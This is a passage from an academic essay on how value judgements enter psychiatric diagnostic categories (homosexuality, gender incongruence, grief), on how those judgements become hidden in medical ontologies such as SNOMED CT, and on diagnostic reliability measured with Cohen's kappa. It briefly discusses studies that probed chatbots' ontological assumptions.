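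The vote does not seem to have reflected a change of mind about homosexuality. Four years later a medical journal sent a questionnaire to 10,000 members of the association. Of the first 2,500 to answer, 69% said that homosexuality was usually a "pathological adaptation", as TIME's *Sexes* reported. Those who answered may not have been typical, but so high a figure would be surprising if the profession had just changed its mind. One explanation, from Zachar and Kendler (2012) in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets*, is that psychiatrists could agree to remove the diagnosis while disagreeing about whether homosexuality was desirable. They only had to accept Spitzer's definition and the evidence that many gay people were neither distressed nor impaired. Spitzer had encouraged this, writing that the association was not calling homosexuality "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality.

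His compromise also included a diagnosis, "sexual orientation disturbance", for people who were troubled by their homosexuality or wanted to change it. DSM-III replaced it in 1980 with "ego-dystonic homosexuality" ("ego-dystonic" means unwanted or at odds with one's idea of oneself). Critics asked whether people of colour who were unhappy about their race, or short people unhappy about their height, were also mentally ill. The association had no good answer and dropped the category in 1987.

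The WHO moved more slowly, listing homosexuality as a sexual deviation from 1948 until ICD-10, approved in 1990. ICD-10 also introduced "ego-dystonic sexual orientation", three years after the Americans had abandoned their version. Cochran, Drescher and colleagues (2014) report in *Proposed Declassification of Disease Categories Related to Sexual Orientation* that a WHO working group later reviewed this and the neighbouring categories. The group found no evidence-based treatment for any of them, and no peer-reviewed reference to "ego-dystonic homosexuality" since 1995. The ICD also had a rule that social deviance or conflict alone is not a mental disorder, and the group thought that much of the distress in question came from rejection and discrimination. It considered the argument that a diagnosis might save someone from execution in countries where gay sex can carry the death penalty, but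 still recommended deleting the categories, and ICD-11 contains none of them.

### Gender

Gender diagnoses first appeared in the DSM in 1980, largely through the work of doctors who, unlike most of their profession, wanted to help the patients. In a 1960s survey, 400 American physicians were asked about a patient who wanted sex reassignment surgery. According to *Queer Diagnoses*, most opposed the operation even if a psychiatrist had found the patient free of psychosis, two years of psychotherapy had changed nothing, and suicide was likely if the surgeon refused. They objected on legal, professional, and moral or religious grounds. Yet three quarters would have let a patient who had already had the surgery elsewhere change their legal papers and marry.

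John Money, Harry Benjamin, Robert Stoller and Richard Green took such patients seriously, and their research was the basis for including "transsexualism" and "gender identity disorder of childhood" in DSM-III. DSM-IV merged the two in 1994 as "gender identity disorder".

When work on DSM-5 began, some activists wanted the American Psychiatric Association to remove gender identity disorder, as it had removed homosexuality. Other transgender people feared that insurers would then stop paying for hormones and surgery. Few gay people had ever needed a diagnosis to get such treatment. DSM-5 (2013) kept the diagnosis but renamed it "gender dysphoria". It requires a marked mismatch, lasting at least six months, between the gender a person experiences and the one assigned at birth, together with significant distress or impairment. DSM-IV had also required distress or impairment, but its name for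 the diagnosis implied that the identity was the disorder. DSM-5 also lets clinicians mark a patient as "posttransition", so that someone whose distress has gone can continue to get hormones.

Since the DSM contains only mental disorders, the association had to keep the condition as a mental disorder or leave it out. The ICD covers all of medicine, so the WHO could list the condition outside the chapter on mental disorders. ICD-11 puts "gender incongruence" in a chapter on conditions related to sexual health. The WHO wanted to reduce stigma but keep a code under which people could get care. A code need not imply that anything is wrong. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, discusses Wakefield's example of the ICD-10 code for a spontaneous delivery, which covers a completely normal birth.

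ICD-11 does not require distress for a diagnosis of gender incongruence. A transgender man with a supportive family and a job he likes may want testosterone without being unhappy. He can have gender incongruence under ICD-11 without having gender dysphoria under DSM-5. If his insurer uses the DSM criteria, he has a reason to describe himself as more distressed than he is.

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that some people have a lasting sense of being a different gender from the one assigned to them, that many of them seek medical help, and that suicide is a serious risk. The disagreement is about what causes these people's distress. Stein, Palk and Kendler (2021), in *What is a mental disorder?*, cite preliminary evidence that the brains of transgender and cisgender people differ in structure, which might indicate a dysfunction. They also cite the argument that stigma and rejection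 cause the distress. Comparing people in more and less accepting surroundings could help settle this. Brain scans are less useful, because brains can differ without either being faulty, as those of left-handed and right-handed people presumably do.

Even if researchers found that all the distress came from rejection, somebody would still have to decide whether the mismatch itself was a condition that needs treatment or an ordinary human difference for which some people want a doctor's help. They would also have to decide how much stigma to accept in return for reliable access to care. Stein and colleagues say that such decisions may require carefully balancing the advantages and disadvantages of medicalisation.

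Some activists object to any diagnosis of gender incongruence, including ICD-11's, because it leaves doctors in charge of who may transition. Other critics say that ICD-11's diagnosis, which doesn't require distress, sets too low a bar for treatments that can be irreversible, or worry that patients will get less psychological help now that the condition is outside the mental disorders chapter.

The childhood category is harder to defend. ICD-11 allows the diagnosis only before puberty and after about two years of incongruence. Treatment at that age does not involve hormones or surgery, so the best reason for an adult diagnosis mostly does not apply. *Queer Diagnoses* reports that during the DSM-5 revision, activists objected to treating gender variance as a symptom of mental disorder. They also called attempts to make gender-variant children accept their birth sex a form of "reparative therapy",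 a term for treatments meant to make gay people heterosexual. Defenders reply that families need specialist counselling, which is hard to fund, teach or study without a diagnostic category. Others fear that a diagnosis will steer a child towards a medical transition the child would not otherwise have pursued.

That fear depends partly on how many of these children still want to transition years later. Older follow-up studies found that most did not. But critics point out that under the earlier criteria a child could qualify without saying that they wanted to be the other gender, so the studies may have included many boys who simply liked dolls. DSM-5 made that desire a requirement, and under ICD-11 behaviour and preferences alone are not enough for the diagnosis. Any forecast about "children with the diagnosis" therefore depends on which manual's criteria the children in the studies met.

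A clinician in the United States who diagnoses gender dysphoria in a child uses the ICD-10-CM code F64.2, which is still officially titled "gender identity disorder of childhood".

### Grief

Under DSM-IV, clinicians were normally to treat depressive symptoms as bereavement rather than depression if they had begun after the death of a loved one and had lasted less than two months. This "bereavement exclusion" did not apply if the person was suicidal, psychotic, severely impaired, slowed down in speech and movement, or preoccupied with feeling worthless. DSM-5 removed the exclusion in 2013 and replaced it with a note that clinicians should use their judgement about normal responses to loss.

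A woman whose husband died five weeks ago might be sad, sleepless, uninterested in anything, unable to concentrate and hardly eating. A clinician using DSM-IV would probably have attributed these symptoms to grief, but one using DSM-5 can diagnose major depression. If her husband had left her instead of dying, either edition would have allowed that diagnosis.

The second comparison was the main argument for the change. As Stein and colleagues point out, DSM-IV did not exclude depression that followed romantic rejection or serious illness, so there seemed to be no reason to exclude it after a death. Consistency is an epistemic value rather than a moral one, but it does not by itself determine whether to drop the exclusion or extend it. Wakefield, whose account of disorder requires a failed internal mechanism, wanted to extend it to people who had lost a marriage or a job, since their sadness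 might also be a normal reaction.

Both sides accepted that most bereaved people recover without treatment and that a few become dangerously depressed. They disagreed about whether, for the people in between, depression soon after a death runs the same course as other depression and is as likely to return. Follow-up studies can answer these questions, at least roughly. The remaining disagreement was a value judgement about which mistake is worse, telling a mourner that she is ill or leaving a depressed widow untreated. Critics gave more weight to the first, which they described as medicalising normal feeling, while supporters gave more weight to the second.

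Prolonged grief disorder is a separate diagnosis for people whose grief does not ease. Its central symptom is intense longing for the dead person, or constant preoccupation with them. ICD-11 requires this to have lasted at least six months since the death. DSM-5-TR, which added the diagnosis to the American manual in 2022, requires at least twelve months for adults but only six for children and adolescents. Both also require the grief to exceed the norms of the person's culture or religion, and clinicians have to judge for themselves whether it does.

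Suppose a father and his 16-year-old son are grieving for the boy's mother, who died eight months ago. Both long for her every day, can't believe she is gone, avoid her friends and feel that life has no meaning. The father has stopped working and the son has stopped going to school. Under ICD-11, both can be diagnosed with prolonged grief disorder. Under DSM-5-TR, the son can be diagnosed now, but the father can't be for another four months, even if nothing about him changes.

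DSM-5-TR is stricter than ICD-11 about diagnosing prolonged grief disorder but more lenient about diagnosing depression in bereaved people. It lets a clinician diagnose depression after two weeks of symptoms, even if the death was very recent. ICD-11 advises clinicians to look for symptoms that last a month or more after the loss and for signs that are unusual in grief, such as guilt about matters unconnected with the dead person.

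There seems to be no natural boundary at six or twelve months. If studies showed that people who still grieved intensely at six months almost never recovered on their own, there would be a strong case for the ICD's six-month threshold. If half of them recovered by the first anniversary, a committee would have to decide whether helping the other half early justified calling them all ill. Choosing a threshold is a matter of inductive risk, and two committees with much the same research available chose differently.

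### General paresis

Many patients in nineteenth-century European asylums had general paresis. Most of these patients were middle-aged men. They became grandiose or forgetful, slurred their words, lost control of their limbs and usually died within a few years. Doctors blamed heredity, drink, overwork and sexual excess. Some suspected syphilis from the 1850s, but many patients had no record of it.

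In 1897 Krafft-Ebing, the psychiatrist who had called homosexuality a disease, reported an experiment in which a doctor inoculated patients who had general paresis with matter from syphilitic sores. None of them developed the early signs of syphilis, which suggested that they already had it. From 1906 the Wassermann blood test detected syphilis in most patients with general paresis, and in 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis bacterium in such patients' brains. Penicillin later made general paresis rare.

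This discovery changed the category in ways no vote could have. It gave doctors a test that separated general paresis from other kinds of insanity with similar symptoms, and it eventually led to a cure. The American edition of ICD-10 now lists general paresis under infectious diseases, as A52.17. The condition left psychiatry gradually, and DSM-II still had a code for psychosis with general paralysis in 1968.

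Values were still involved, but nobody had to argue about them because everyone agreed that madness, paralysis and an early death were bad. The discovery showed what the disease was and who had it, but did not change that agreement. A similar discovery would not have ended the dispute about homosexuality. If biologists had found a single gene for it in 1973, Socarides could have called the gene a defect and Marmor could have called it a normal variant.

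### Where a value-free account can resist

The 1974 referendum is weak evidence that moral values decided the matter, although people who think psychiatry is unscientific often cite it. Astronomers also settled a classification by vote when they stopped calling Pluto a planet in 2006. Zachar and Kendler report that an earlier working group had split evenly, with seven members for keeping Pluto as a planet, seven against and seven for a compromise. Scientists may have to vote when the evidence fits more than one definition and they need an answer soon. A defender of value-free classification can argue that this is all psychiatrists did in 1973.

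The comparison fails when the effects of the choice are considered. Pluto is the same whatever astronomers call it, but Zachar and Kendler note that being homosexual is a different experience in a society that regards it as a disorder. Spitzer weighed consequences for people as well as the classification itself, and his paper mentioned that his proposal would remove one of the justifications for denying people their civil rights.

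Boorse has a stronger reply because he leaves harm out of the definition of disease. One of his examples is the cherry angioma, a tiny, harmless red spot on the skin that medical reference books list as a disorder. On his view, Spitzer's test of distress or impairment could at most justify leaving homosexuality off a practical list of diseases, not show that it was healthy. He allows for such lists, which he calls "disease-plus" concepts. They add a requirement to the biological concept of disease, such as that the disease be harmful, treatable or worth covering by insurance. Values enter only through these added requirements.

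That position is coherent, but it makes the status of homosexuality depend on an unsettled question about evolution and reproduction. Bingham, writing in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, objects that psychiatrists wanted a definition of mental disorder largely to prevent another mistake of this kind, so a fact-based definition that fails to exclude homosexuality does not serve its main purpose. Boorse could answer that the protection should come from ethics, since having a disease is no reason to lose one's job or one's rights. Spitzer similarly added that he did not mean to justify the irrational denial of civil rights to people with real disorders. But the psychiatrists who voted in 1973 and 1974 were deciding what belonged in a manual that employers and courts relied on, and for that decision they would have had to add a value judgement, a "plus", to Boorse's theory.

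Homosexuality therefore best supports the claim that values decided the category. Research discredited the belief that gay people were always ill, but the rest of the dispute depended on whether heterosexuality was a standard everyone ought to meet. The gender case supports the claim too, but less clearly, because the source of the distress is a factual question and much of the argument has been about how to get insurers to pay. Grief is the easiest case for a defender of value-free classification, because the two sides wanted much the same things for the bereaved, and better evidence about who recovers might bring the thresholds of six and twelve months closer together.

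## How value judgements become hidden in formal ontologies

DSM-5-TR states that an adult must have grieved for twelve months before a clinician may diagnose prolonged grief disorder, so readers can see the rule and disagree with it. An insurer's software receives only a code. It will treat a widow with the code differently from one without it, but the claim doesn't include the twelve-month rule or the judgement that eleven months would be too short.

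A value judgement is hidden when it affects what people or software infer from a category but nobody can see it where the category is used. This can happen even if nobody concealed it. The judgement may be in a published manual or an editor's notes, and codes save time partly because their users don't have to read those documents. It can also be hidden from one person and obvious to another, such as the psychiatrist who counted the months.

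Hidden value judgements are more serious in formal ontologies because software draws further conclusions from each category. A loosely defined basic term can hide a judgement, a narrower category can inherit one from a broader category, and someone mapping one vocabulary onto another can introduce one. What the ontology leaves out can also reflect a judgement.

### A basic term: "clinically abnormal"

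In *Foundations for a realist ontology of mental disease*, Ceusters and Smith (2010) set out to give psychiatry clearer basic terms than the DSM offers. As realists about ontologies, they think an ontology should represent the kinds of things that exist, according to the best current science, and not just the concepts or words clinicians use. They build on the Ontology of General Medical Science (OGMS), a set of very general medical terms that more specialised ontologies can share.

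OGMS separates three things that doctors often treat as one. A disorder is a part of the body, or a combination of parts, that is clinically abnormal. A disease is a disposition, which a person has because of a disorder, to undergo pathological processes. A diagnosis is a statement that someone has a disease. Ceusters and Smith add that a mental disorder is a disorder in an anatomical structure involved in mental functioning.

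They mention a finding that people with major depression have extra cells in the limbic thalamus, a region deep in the brain. Suppose these cells turn out to help cause depression, and an editor enters them in the ontology as a disorder. Software can then infer that they are a mental disorder, that the disposition they produce is a mental disease, and that a note recording the disease is a diagnosis. If the editor enters them as a harmless variation, none of this follows. The software can't determine which entry is right, because that depends on whether the cells are "clinically abnormal", a phrase OGMS explains in ordinary English.

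The first of the explanation's three conditions is that the abnormality must not be part of the "life plan" for an organism of the relevant type. This excludes pregnancy and ageing, although both make pain and death more likely. But someone has to choose the relevant type, which is the difficulty Kingma found in Boorse's reference classes. Someone also has to decide what that type's life plan includes. Socarides, for instance, could have said that homosexuality was not part of the human plan, and a biologist looking for a cure for ageing might object to the ontology's claim that ageing is.

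The second condition is a causal link to a raised risk of pain, suffering or other feelings of illness, or of death or dysfunction. It doesn't matter how the risk arises. Whatever in John Fryer's brain made him gay was causally linked to suffering, since he had lost a post for being gay. Ceusters and Smith test their framework on Pies's model, which requires the suffering to be intrinsic to the condition and not simply the result of society's punishment. OGMS has no such requirement. The word "dysfunction" is also a problem, because Ceusters and Smith say that diseases can themselves be described as dysfunctions. If the word means the same in both places, the definition is circular.

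Finally, the raised risk must exceed "a certain threshold level", but OGMS gives no figure for it. Suppose a variation in the brain raises a person's chance of severe depression from 10% to 13%. The variation counts as a disorder if the threshold is two percentage points, but not if it is five. A single threshold would also have to cover very different harms, so someone would need to decide how much extra pain is as bad as a small extra risk of death.

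Ceusters and Smith's account of mental health leaves still more to judgement. They write that in a mentally healthy person, perceptions and emotions coincide with reality and behaviour is "appropriate to its context". They discuss people who prefer solitude in a society that prizes company. Whether such behaviour is appropriate depends on how far one shares the society's opinion of company. However, the formal definitions don't contain the phrase "appropriate to its context", and a solitary person would also need a physical disorder to count as ill.

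Ceusters and Smith accept that many medical thresholds are arbitrary, but argue that they govern how doctors use words, not what diseases patients have. Doctors may call a pain chronic only after three months, but a pain that will last for years does not become a different kind of pain at that point. Similarly, two otherwise similar patients with IQs of 33 and 35 do not have different diseases, even if the ICD-10 cut-off for severe intellectual disability falls between them. Ceusters and Smith distinguish the disease, which is in the patient, from the diagnosis, which is in the clinician's mind or the record. Influenza is the same infection all over the world, however people describe it, and they expect the same of schizophrenia.

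This is a good defence of some diagnoses. The bacterium that causes syphilis was in the brains of patients with general paresis long before their doctors knew it. The defence works less well for the general category of disorder. Ceusters and Smith contrast definitions that merely regulate how a word is used, such as that of chronic pain, with definitions that describe a real kind of thing, and give "disorder" as an example of the second. But their definition of disorder also depends on a threshold. A realist could reply that the threshold may be a natural one, if the risk jumps sharply at some point. That may happen with particular conditions, but scientists would have to discover it for each one, and the definition would still apply to conditions where they found no jump.

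Normativists would raise the same objection to Ceusters and Smith's realist definitions that Sisti, Young and Caplan made to the Research Domain Criteria. Ceusters and Smith describe mental disease as a "clinically significant" deviation from mental health, and they come close to conceding the objection when they say that cultures differ over which mental conditions are clinically significant. The realists may well be right that schizophrenia is the same thing everywhere, but nobody can use their definitions to classify a disputed condition as a disorder without making a value judgement. A user who finds such a condition listed in the ontology will not see that judgement.

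### Inheritance: "Counseling about disease"

SNOMED CT's formal definitions also don't state what a disease is, although a great many other entries depend on that concept, including some that don't name diseases.

One example comes from *Appropriate replacement of "Counseling for homosexuality"*, a discussion page for SNOMED CT contributors, not a record of official decisions. Canada bans conversion therapy, the attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. A participant reported that Canada Health Infoway, which promotes digital health records in Canada, wanted to remove terms that might be connected with it. One idea was to replace "Counseling for homosexuality" with "Sexual identity-related affirmative psychotherapy". While working on this, the Canadians noticed that the entries for counselling about sexuality and about self-esteem both came under "Counseling about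 disease". Another contributor thought this link dated from February 2022.

"Counseling about disease" is a defined concept, so software can find its members automatically. Nictiz's *counselen over ziekte (verrichting)*, an entry in the Dutch online edition of SNOMED CT, lists the concept's method as counselling and its focus as a disorder. Find-A-Code's *Genetic counseling 79841006* lists the same method for genetic counselling, with hereditary disease as the focus. Hereditary disease is a kind of disease, so a reasoner places genetic counselling under "Counseling about disease", which seems sensible.

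A reasoner can also draw conclusions in the other direction, from the broader category to the narrower one:

1. Counselling related to sexuality is a kind of counselling about disease.
2. All counselling about disease has a disease as its focus.
3. Therefore all counselling related to sexuality has a disease as its focus.

The argument is valid. It proves only that every such session deals with some disease, not that sexuality is one, but even that is false of a teenager who wants advice about coming out to his parents. If a hospital searched its records for patients counselled about a disease, the results would include him, with no explanation. An editor may have placed the sexuality entry under disease counselling by hand. Alternatively, someone may have given the entry a focus that was itself classified under disease, and the software inferred the placement from that. In that case, perhaps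 nobody considered whether talking about sexuality means talking about a disease.

The entry that first worried the Canadians may not have had this problem. A mid-2024 copy of Find-A-Code's *Homosexuality counseling 313079007* lists "Counseling for homosexuality" as still active, but classifies it under psychosexual and behavioural counselling. The entry's focus is the concept "Homosexual", which SNOMED CT treats as a finding, not a disease. Someone checking the vocabulary for offensive names would have noticed this entry and missed "Counseling for self-esteem".

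The two misplaced entries seem to have moved since. In a December 2025 copy of the Dutch edition, Nictiz lists neither of them directly under "Counseling about disease". The list includes counselling about depression and eating disorders, and guidance for people with gender dysphoria during the "real-life phase", a period of living in the gender they identify with. This last entry is there because SNOMED CT classifies gender dysphoria as a disorder, so anyone who objects to its position would have to dispute that classification.

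Contributors who want to remove one judgement can introduce another in the same way. On a second discussion page, *Updates on Trans-Related Diagnostics*, a contributor wanted SNOMED CT to stop treating transgender people as ill. They proposed making gender incongruence a subtype of gender dysphoria, defined as a feeling of discomfort or distress. This would have defined everyone with gender incongruence as distressed, including the contented transgender man in the earlier example. Another participant asked why incongruence was a subtype at all.

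### Mapping between vocabularies

A mapping links each entry in one vocabulary to the closest entry in another so people can move records between systems. This can carry old judgements into a new vocabulary. The same contributor said that many of SNOMED CT's gender terms came in 2001 from Read version 3, an older British code set, and that some of the imported codes, including one for "sodomy", dated back to the first DSM. The concept "Homosexual" had subtypes called "Latent homosexual state" and "Compulsive overt homosexual state" until March 2022, according to Find-A-Code.

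Retiring a term does not remove it from other people's copies. "Symptomatic homosexual state" stopped being a subtype of "Homosexual" in 2018, but HealthAssure's *SNOMED CT Concept 87262002*, a reference page updated in May 2026, still describes it as a concept readers may see in patients' problem lists.

It matters whether SNOMED CT classes a gender term as a disorder or only as a finding. A finding is the result of an observation or assessment, and may be perfectly normal. *Gender harmony*, a 2021 paper on data standards, says that SNOMED International almost always represents gender concepts as findings because they are interpretations of separate observations. "Gender identity disorder" and "gender dysphoria" were exceptions. A proposal on the contributors' page would move gender dysphoria to the findings, so that it would no longer inherit whatever the ontology asserts about diseases.

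In *Transphobia, encoded*, Ram, Kronk and colleagues (2022) argued more broadly that the SNOMED CT and ICD-10-CM vocabularies treat being transgender as a pathology, have no adequate place for nonbinary patients, and use derogatory or outdated language. They drew on their own experiences to show how this harms transgender people in healthcare, and concluded that there was no easy fix. Personal experience is good evidence that such harm occurs, but not of how often. The complaints also need different remedies, since new labels would fix only the language.

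SNOMED International has since partly addressed the first complaint. Its release notes, *SNOMED CT June 2026 International Edition* (2026), announce that it has retired "gender identity disorder" and twelve related entries, several of which classified adults by whom they were attracted to. The stated reason is a clinical consensus that gender identity is not pathological in itself, although a person may need help with distress about it.

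The notes list two possible replacements for the old entries: gender dysphoria, which is still a disorder, and gender incongruence, which is a finding. A hospital updating a record from 2015 has to choose between them. If the record doesn't mention whether the patient was distressed, the honest course is to ask her or leave the choice open. A programmer in a hurry might instead convert every old record to the first replacement on the list. Thousands of patients would then be recorded as having a current disorder because of a default setting, and their doctors would see only the up-to-date term.

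A further mapping takes the records back to an older classification. SNOMED International's official ICD-10 map still uses the WHO's 2016 version, which has a group of "gender identity disorders" but no category of gender incongruence. Hospitals can change the wording that patients see more easily than the category behind it. In 2022, Children's Minnesota told staff in *diagnosis code for gender dysphoria* that the word "Transsexualism" had been appearing beside code F64.0 in parts of the record visible to patients. The hospital moved the word to the end of the options list and added an alert asking staff to choose "gender dysphoria". The old word could still appear in some fields that patients don't see, and the code remained F64.0, in the chapter on mental disorders.

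Two vocabularies can also use the same name for categories with a different status. Mouse Genome Informatics, a database for research on mouse genetics, includes a browser for the Disease Ontology, a formal classification of human diseases. A copy from January 2025 lists gender incongruence as a kind of "sexual health disorder", beside "ego-dystonic sexual orientation", which the WHO dropped from ICD-11. Software that matched entries by name would link this disorder to gender incongruence in SNOMED CT, where it is classified as a finding.

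Researchers face a similar choice when they search medical records for transgender patients. Baumgartner (2023) lists gender identity codes from several vocabularies, including "Gender identity disorder" from SNOMED CT and "Transgender Persons" from MeSH, the subject headings of the US National Library of Medicine. Searching with both finds more patients than searching with either alone. But the first is a diagnosis and the second a description of people, and an analyst who receives a single column headed "transgender" can't tell which patients came from which code. *When algorithms infer gender* describes an American health system that identified such patients partly by looking for "transgender" in the problem list, where doctors track current medical conditions.

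### Omission

A judgement is hardest to notice when the ontology contains nothing to look at. This can happen in the course of translating a manual into logic. One DSM-IV criterion for autism was a lack of varied, spontaneous make-believe play appropriate to the child's developmental level. The framework that Ceusters and Smith use does not recognise absences as things, so they sketch another way of recording that a boy called Jim lacks such play:

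*not (Jim takes part in some make-believe play)*

A computer can process this formula, but the formula omits the words "varied" and "appropriate". A boy who acts out the same scene with his trains every day might meet the DSM's criterion, but he doesn't meet the formula, and a newborn baby does. Ceusters and Smith offer the formula only as a rough illustration. A fuller version could include age and variety, but its writer would have to decide how much variety is enough.

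Code lists have gaps too. Haffer and Thun report that ICD-10 and ICD-11 code many sex-specific diseases incompletely. On the page about trans-related diagnostics, a contributor complained that SNOMED CT had no way to record that someone's gender dysphoria had gone, so doctors had to keep describing contented patients as dysphoric. The contributor proposed adding "gender euphoria" and "gender congruence". An omission is a value judgement when an editor has decided that the missing thing isn't worth recording, but the editor may just not have got round to adding it.

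In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) argue that critics of AI concentrate on values, such as whether a system treats groups fairly, and overlook what the system allows people to think or talk about. They use "ontology" in a philosophical sense, to mean people's assumptions about what exists or is possible, not a computer file. (Alignment theorists use the word to mean the categories in which an AI system represents the world.) Haghighi and colleagues give the example of a therapy application. A critic concerned with values might ask whose identities it ignores, while they would also ask whether it allows for healing as something a community does together. An application that treats every patient equally well could still be designed on the assumption that each must recover alone.

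Haghighi and colleagues put 14 questions, once each, to four chatbots: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard. When asked what a human is, Bard and GPT-4 gave separate biological and cultural definitions, but these all started from the human being as a biological individual. Bard later described humans as interconnected beings, but only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western views. The chatbots also tended to name Western schools of thought individually while grouping others under headings such as "African ontologies". The researchers conclude that varied ideas can be present in the training data and still not appear in ordinary answers, so adding more varied data may not be enough.

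The evidence for this is thin. One answer per question isn't enough to separate a chatbot's habits from chance, and the researchers acknowledge this by calling the exercise a probe and not an audit. The models are also several generations old. Some of the questions asked the chatbots to describe their own assumptions, and *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models* (Köhler and Neuhaus, 2024) gives a reason to distrust the replies. When asked for the most general categories it used, ChatGPT 3.5 gave categories from the philosophical literature that were not necessarily the ones in its other answers. In one session it described national flags as both physical and abstract, and then as physical and not abstract. Köhler and Neuhaus learned more from indirect questions, such as how a monkey differs from a hammer. "What is a human?" is closer to that kind of question, so the answers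 to it are the most useful part of the exercise.

The second exercise has firmer evidence, because Haghighi and colleagues could read the published design and code of the system they examined. Generative Agents is a simulated town in which a language model controls 25 characters. The software scores each character's stored memories for relevance, recency and importance to decide which to put in the prompt. The language model assigns the importance scores. In the developers' example, breaking up with a partner scores high and eating breakfast in one's room scores low. Dreams get no score, because the software records only what happens while the characters are awake.

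Haghighi and colleagues did not test how the characters would behave under a different scheme, so they can't show how much the scores matter. But a low-scoring memory is less likely to reach the prompt, and someone watching the town would see only that a character never mentions breakfast. A person recovering from anorexia might well consider breakfast the most important event of the day.

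## When a diagnostic category is valid

Even if the editors of an ontology state every value judgement in it, its categories may still be bad. To judge a category, people also need to know its reliability and its validity. Reliability is the degree to which different assessors put the same person in the category. Validity is the degree to which the category picks out something real or useful for a stated purpose, such as explanation, prognosis or choice of treatment.

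A diagnostic category can be reliable without being valid. In 1970, a psychiatrist could diagnose homosexuality by asking the patient, and a second psychiatrist who asked the same question would normally have got the same answer, but their agreement was not evidence that the patient was ill.

### Cohen's kappa

The obvious way to measure reliability is to count how often two assessors agree, but some of their agreement will be luck. If two clinicians each gave a diagnosis to 5% of their patients at random, they would agree about roughly 90% of them, because both would usually say no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

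*κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)*

Pₒ is the proportion of patients on whom the assessors agree. Pₑ is the proportion on whom they would agree by chance, given how often each makes the diagnosis. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020), in *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, compared the results of two interviews with each of 60 people. For major depression at any time in the person's life, they got these numbers:

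| | Second interview: no | Second interview: yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interview: no | 37 | 3 | 40 |
| First interview: yes | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 60 |

The interviews gave the same result for 37 + 17 = 54 people, so Pₒ is 0.900. Each interview gave a diagnosis of depression for a third of the group. By chance, both would be positive for 1/3 × 1/3 of the people and negative for 2/3 × 2/3, which makes Pₑ 0.556. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556), or about 0.77.

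For social anxiety disorder, kappa was only 0.29, even though the two interviews gave the same result for about 80% of people. Of the 48 people with matching results, 44 were not diagnosed with the disorder in either interview. Only four people received the diagnosis both times, while twelve received it once.

### The DSM-5 field trials

Before publishing DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association tested its criteria at eleven centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis, and then went through a computerised checklist of symptoms. Regier and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, reported reasonably precise kappas for 23 diagnoses, including these:

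| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
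| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults, proposed) | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 |

A value of 0.28 means that if two clinicians each diagnose major depression in 30 of the same 100 patients, about the average rate at the four adult sites, they will agree on only about 15 of those 30. For PTSD, if each clinician diagnoses 44 of 100 patients, they will agree on about 36.

Regier and colleagues call a kappa between 0.40 and 0.59 "good" and one between 0.20 and 0.39 "questionable". Critics had objected to such lenient standards before the results came out. The letter *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* points out that researchers studying children's skin lesions had described kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor". The critics have a point about the word "good", but a kappa of 0.28 is too low for one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, whatever label it is given.

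Part of the explanation is that most patients had more than one problem. Suppose a veteran has nightmares, drinks heavily, worries constantly and has lost interest in everything. One clinician may record four disorders, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all of it. They agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three, which is roughly the pattern Regier and colleagues found at their Houston site. DSM-III prevented some of these disagreements with rules that let a more severe diagnosis override a lesser one. Later editions dropped many of the rules because clinicians were losing useful information about their patients. A committee could therefore raise kappa by bringing the rules back, without anyone learning more about mental illness.

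The editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* blames the breadth of the criteria for depression, which cover both gravely disabled patients and many people who never seek treatment. It also notes that the clinicians had to decide after one interview, whereas in practice they could watch the illness develop. How they asked questions may matter too. Hoyer and colleagues got 0.77 for depression with a computer-assisted interview, though they studied different people and asked about their whole lives, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

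A diagnostic category can be valid even when clinicians apply it inconsistently. General paresis was a real disease in the 1850s, though doctors then would often have disagreed about who had it. Regier and colleagues argue that a diagnosis can't be valid without being reliable, because patients whom clinicians sort inconsistently won't share a cause or respond alike to treatment. This is right about the groups that clinicians actually assemble, but not about the category itself. Low kappa is evidence of label noise, meaning mistakes in applying a category to individual cases, which better interviews or a blood test can reduce. Kappa can't detect construct errors, which are defects in the category itself that remain even when everyone applies it correctly.

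### Robins and Guze's five tests

Psychiatrists needed some other way to check their categories. *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (Robins and Guze, 1970) proposed five kinds of study. Researchers first describe the typical patient, including symptoms, age and common triggers. They look for laboratory findings, which may include psychological tests and post-mortem results. They set criteria to exclude people with other disorders. They then follow the patients for years to see whether the diagnosis holds and the illness takes a similar course. Finally, they check whether the disorder is unusually common among the patients' relatives.

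Robins and Guze applied this method to schizophrenia. From the follow-up and family studies, they concluded that patients with the diagnosis who recovered well had a different illness from those who did not. Psychiatrists had often assumed that the patients who recovered had a mild form of the same illness. DSM-III later gave many such patients a separate diagnosis, schizophreniform disorder.

The DSM-5 steering committee still used a list of eleven tests descended from these, but their results can conflict. For example, family studies might support merging two diagnoses whose patients respond to different drugs. In *An Analysis of Objectivity in the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab cites five ways of combining such evidence, one of which is to bring in values openly, but says that none of them settles the problem.

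### Valid or merely useful?

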